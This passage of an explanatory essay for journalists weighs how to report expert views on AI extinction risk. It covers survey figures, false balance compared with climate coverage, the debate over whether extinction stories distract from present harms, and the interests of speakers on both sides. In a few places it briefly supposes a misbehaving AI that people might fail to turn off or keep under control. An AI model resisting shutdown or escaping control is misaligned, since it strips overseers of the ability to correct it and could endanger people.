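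More recent polls suggest that concern is widespread, though they measure things other than the risk of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe within five years. Catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, far short of extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A person could support that policy while thinking extinction very unlikely.

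### What the sceptics doubt

Many sceptics doubt that AGI is near. In Field's sample, 42 per cent agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. This objection goes out of date faster than the others, so a reporter who quotes it should check whether the speaker still holds it. By late 2024, according to Hashim, even LeCun expected AGI within a decade or two.

Other sceptics doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 AAAI members in which 76 per cent thought this unlikely. The finding is evidence against forecasts that rely on scale alone, but researchers may find new approaches, and AI systems may help them do so.

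The doubts most relevant to extinction are about control. Of Field's respondents, 35 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 37 per cent thought future systems would be tools without goals of their own. If they are right, AGI could arrive next year without threatening human survival.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a subtler view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of change to depend mostly on how fast people and organisations adapt. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Narayanan's 2023 remark that AI was "nowhere near capable enough" is therefore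 a bad guide to their current view. A reporter covering Christiano's lectures could have set their argument against his, and both sides would at least have been discussing the same systems.

### One voice on each side

When a story gives equal space to one expert who accepts a claim and one who rejects it, whether it misleads readers depends on how experts divide over that claim. The climate figure below comes from the 2008 poll that Jones cited. The AI figures come from one question in Grace and colleagues' survey, about the chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

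| Claim | Accept | Do not accept | Effect of one voice each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity has played a significant part in the warming | 97% | 3% | Dissenters get about 17 times their share |
| The chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI is at least 5% | 58% | 42% | Sceptics get slightly more than their share |
| The chance is at least 10% | 38% | 62% | Those who warn get somewhat more than their share |
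| The chance is at least 25% | 10% | 90% | Those who warn get five times their share |

For the climate claim, the format is badly misleading. For the claim that the AI risk is not negligible, it is close to fair if the threshold is 5 per cent. It is also tolerable at 10 per cent, where as many as 51 per cent accepted the claim in the other versions of the question. At 25 per cent the format again creates false balance, but now Weiss-Blatt is the one who can fairly object. A story that pairs a researcher who expects catastrophe with one who doesn't, without saying that the first is in a small minority, makes the pessimist's view look more common than it is.

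So neither Hashim's comparison nor hers works for "AI risk" in general. *An International Agreement*, which advocates a treaty, makes the same mistake when it cites the 38 per cent as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. The survey's finding that 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority would have been better support.

### Thermometers, signatures and samples

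The table makes the two subjects look more alike than they are. The climate scientists were explaining warming that thermometers had already recorded, while the AI researchers were forecasting the effects of machines that nobody had built. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked, far more than rewording a question would change a climate scientist's estimate of past carbon dioxide levels.

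Someone who takes the risk seriously can reply that requiring evidence as strong as that for climate change sets an impossible standard. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to measure it, so a newsroom that waits for such evidence will never report the danger in time. This is a good argument for covering a forecast, but it doesn't justify presenting the forecast as a finding.

Given who signed the 2023 extinction statement, concern about AI extinction risk is not a fringe belief. But the signatories are not a representative sample of the field, so the statement can't be used to estimate what proportion of researchers share that concern.

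Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered almost the same question as the AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median estimate was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median. People who attend a talk on existential risk are not a representative sample, and the same caution applies to a conference of safety researchers or a list of a company's critics.

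Reporters who ask a chatbot for the expert view will get an answer that understates how much experts disagree. Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90 per cent of the models' estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. Kauk suspects that the models are averaging what people have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

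The stakes still justify prominent coverage, even when experts are divided. This part of Hashim's argument holds without the comparison to climate denial. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). If a patient's doctors were split as the AI researchers were, with 38 in 100 giving at least a 10 per cent chance of death, the patient would want to know at once, without waiting for the other 62 to agree. Dietterich's doubt about the size of the number still applies, since he thinks few respondents analysed the risk carefully, but he dealt with that by proposing to fund research that would assess each risk properly.

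### A climate panel for AI

Climate reporters can rely on the UN's climate panel, which reviews the research and states how confident scientists are in each finding. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a review that Bengio chairs, with a large team of experts and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Reporters can use it to settle some questions, such as what current systems can do and which safeguards have failed in tests. Because it reviews a body of research, it is also a better source than a single professor who happens to be available.

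The International AI Safety Report is less useful to reporters on extinction. Its first edition, in January 2025, described experts as divided over loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. A reporter can use that description, but it provides no figure like the 97 per cent agreement among climate scientists. Governments also approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries hard for any government to disown later. They do not approve the AI report this way. Sceptics may add that Bengio, who chairs the report, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. His view is no great problem if the team includes people who disagree with him. It matters more that the research is thin. The 2026 edition's references on extinction include Field's survey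 of 111 people.

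## Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Even a warning that deserves coverage can do damage if it crowds out something more pressing. Critics who make the distraction argument say that focusing on extinction risk draws attention or action away from present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation, lost work and surveillance. They often treat three separate claims as one, namely that extinction stories make audiences care less about present harms, take up space in the news, and use up the time and money of governments and funders. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* (2023), for example, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argued that talk of hypothetical risks distracts both the public and regulators. A survey of the public could test Baker's claim about the public, but not the claim about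 regulators.

### The critics' reasons

The argument predates the 2023 extinction statement. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Its first footnote cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected to the letter, writing that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

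They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but disagreed about who is to blame for the harms. Talk of "powerful digital minds", they argued, makes people imagine a sentient being behind the output and overlook the companies that are exploiting workers and concentrating power. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also attributes the harms to the acts of people and corporations. The Future of Life Institute replied that it recognised present harms, including discrimination and damage to workers. But the four had accused it of setting the wrong priorities, not of denying those harms.

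*Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argued against doomsday talk for two reasons. It said the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also said such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both reasons could hold even if readers stayed interested in bias and misinformation.

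AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, has a more philosophical objection. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), takes long-term risks seriously but rejects one way of ranking them. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs anything affecting only people alive today, including human rights. On this view, the calculation would lead even a well-informed person to rank present harms lower.

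A defender of the warnings can leave out future people and argue that a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive still amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. But Loi and colleagues also object to the 1 per cent. They write that such figures are personal judgements collected in polls, unlike the frequencies observed in repeated coin flips. They add that rights violations could erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against any existential threat. They think this route to disaster gets too little attention because it is hard to model.

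Lennard wrote in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had joined calls to slow AI development. She declined to guess whether the executives were sincere, but argued that in either case talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. It came, she added, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the timing also counts against her argument, since that opposition grew during the three years after the extinction statement and the warnings evidently had not prevented it.

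### What headlines did to readers' concern

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the best test of the claim about audiences. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate risks, and a third only about AI's benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

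Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

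| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines when first tested | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six estimates are positive. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Of the increases, only the 0.18 remained significant after that correction. The results make a large distracting effect on readers unlikely, but they don't show that extinction stories make people more worried about present harms. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do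 so.

The experiments have limits that matter for journalism. Reading five headlines in a survey is a weak imitation of watching weeks of television coverage like that of September 2026. Participants could also give everything a high score, whereas a person with an hour to read the news has to choose. And the stories about extinction did not replace stories about present harms, such as biased hiring software. When an editor does replace one with the other, readers' concern about the present harm might fade because nobody has reminded them of it.

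Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title suggests, saying in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly describes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

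### Space in the news

University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who think journalists do the public a disservice when they invite predictions of distant disaster. Front-page space is limited, but an extinction story could displace a product launch or a story unrelated to AI rather than one about present harms. It could also attract readers who then read about surveillance. The content studies that Nielsen summarised found that industry led the coverage, which suggests that much of the space was going to products anyway.

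The closest thing to a measurement is a 2023 analysis of Google search data from January 2022, which later defenders of the warnings have relied on. For each standard deviation that interest in existential risk from AI rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by about the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent opponent of the big technology companies, also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

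This is weak evidence, as its writer admitted. ChatGPT was making people curious about everything to do with AI, and the statistical correction for that works only if no other hidden cause affected both kinds of search. "Copyright" is also a much wider subject than AI. The writer worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. Above all, searches show what the public wanted to know and can't show which stories editors cut. To test the claim about news space, someone would have to count stories on present harms in the weeks before and after a burst of extinction coverage, and compare them with the same weeks at outlets that ran little of that coverage.

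### Governments and funders

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the political version as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

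Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, even though it came five months after the extinction statement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues did allow that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

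Their reconstruction makes the argument too easy to defeat, because it requires a critic to show all four effects when one would be enough. The examples also show that politicians continued to deal with present harms, but not that they would have done no more without the warnings. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and the paper relies on the search analysis described above.

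Summits provided better evidence for the critics for a time. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. But Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. It supports the change, arguing that more urgent risks should get most of policymakers' time.

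The two sides cite different evidence about funding. Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed to AI safety research. They also note that Open Philanthropy's fellowship scheme placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, later one of the four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. The 2023 analysis looked at whether groups working on present harms had lost support. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times the yearly rate of its 2021 grant, and gave DAIR $1.1 million over two. That November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without a timetable.

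So safety research may have far more money than its critics without having taken anything from them. To show that it diverted money or attention, AlgorithmWatch would need to find a funder that switched to safety research, or a senator who dropped a surveillance bill to work on superintelligence. The grants don't rule out a diversion either, since foundations plan months ahead and a change in fashion might take years to reach their budgets.

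The concern in *Nature* that talk of doom weakens regulation also looks doubtful as a general rule. On the day Lennard's article appeared, the left-wing magazine *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) advised being afraid and regulating aggressively.

### Who gains from a warning

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction advertises the product's power. Customers may reasonably suppose that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also handle everyday office tasks. AI companies need enormous investment, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public. Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker means it to be, but he does not conclude that the danger is invented.

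That makes the claim fairer than an accusation of lying, but also harder to test. Some facts don't fit it well. Lennard noted that AI shares had fallen during the September warnings. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs, a much more ordinary pitch than fear. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, has dismissed fears about the technology by comparing it to a microwave oven, though he would have good reason to encourage those fears if they reliably sold AI.

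A commercial motive, even if proven, would not change the size of the risk. A drug company has a financial interest in saying that a disease is dangerous, and the disease may still be dangerous. But a motive is a reason to give the speaker's word less weight when there is no other evidence. Motives also vary by speaker. Altman has a product to sell, but Hinton no longer does. Advocacy groups don't have a product either, but a frightening forecast can help them raise money from donors.

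The philosopher Émile Torres wants reporters to look at ideology as well as money. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) says that many of the people journalists quote on extinction belong to a movement Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Torres, the movement's goal is for "posthuman" successors to colonise the universe, and the leading AI companies grew out of it. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, also takes the risk of extinction seriously, and warns that our species would probably die out even if superintelligence did what the movement's members want.

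Torres's critique is most useful to reporters for its point about the term "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Torres reads Bostrom's definition as covering anything that would prevent a posthuman future. A source who says "existential" may therefore mean something other than everyone dying, and a reporter should ask which meaning is intended. The label "TESCREAL" is less useful because it puts Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, in the same movement as the companies trying to build it. A reader given only the label would miss their most important disagreement. Stating a source's employer, funders and relevant beliefs would be more informative.

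Sceptics should face the same questions about their interests. LeCun worked for Meta when he mocked the warnings, and so did Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, when he said that current problems deserved full attention and speculative ones did not. Meta was building advanced AI and stood to bear the cost of regulation. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported ties on both sides, noting that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute and that Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the institute's letter, worked for the AI company Hugging Face.

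Outlets should also disclose who funds their journalists, though these ties would not prove a story wrong. An outlet that publishes a Tarbell fellow's story on extinction risk should say who paid for the fellowship, name the donors behind it, and explain whether any of them had a say in the work. It should do the same for a reporter whose post depends on a technology company or on a foundation devoted to present harms.

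### Two kinds of critic

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the extinction statement, argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that in May 2023 the world already had a pandemic, a war that made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and a changing climate. It adds that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres. This is a good challenge to the executives' behaviour, but someone could accept all of it and still put the chance of extinction this century at 10 per cent.

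A news story that follows Hubinger's estimate with a quotation from Lennard therefore only looks balanced. He gave a probability, and she explicitly set aside what people like him believe to discuss whom the warnings serve. A reader may conclude that experts dispute his number, when nobody in the story has done so. A computer scientist who thinks AI will always be easy to switch off does dispute the risk, but it would be the opposite mistake to conclude from this that governments are doing enough about biased software.

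Some critics make two claims that a reporter can separate. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and also said that focusing on it draws attention from what matters now. Her first remark answers Hubinger directly. The second depends partly on the first, because almost any attention to the danger would be wasted if the risk were negligible, but very little would be if it were 10 per cent.

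Present harms and catastrophic risks can also overlap. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Reporters can find out where critics stand by asking how likely they think extinction is and what they think should get less attention as a result. Some who complain of distraction take the risk seriously, as AlgorithmWatch does, and reporters who present them as sceptics misrepresent their views.
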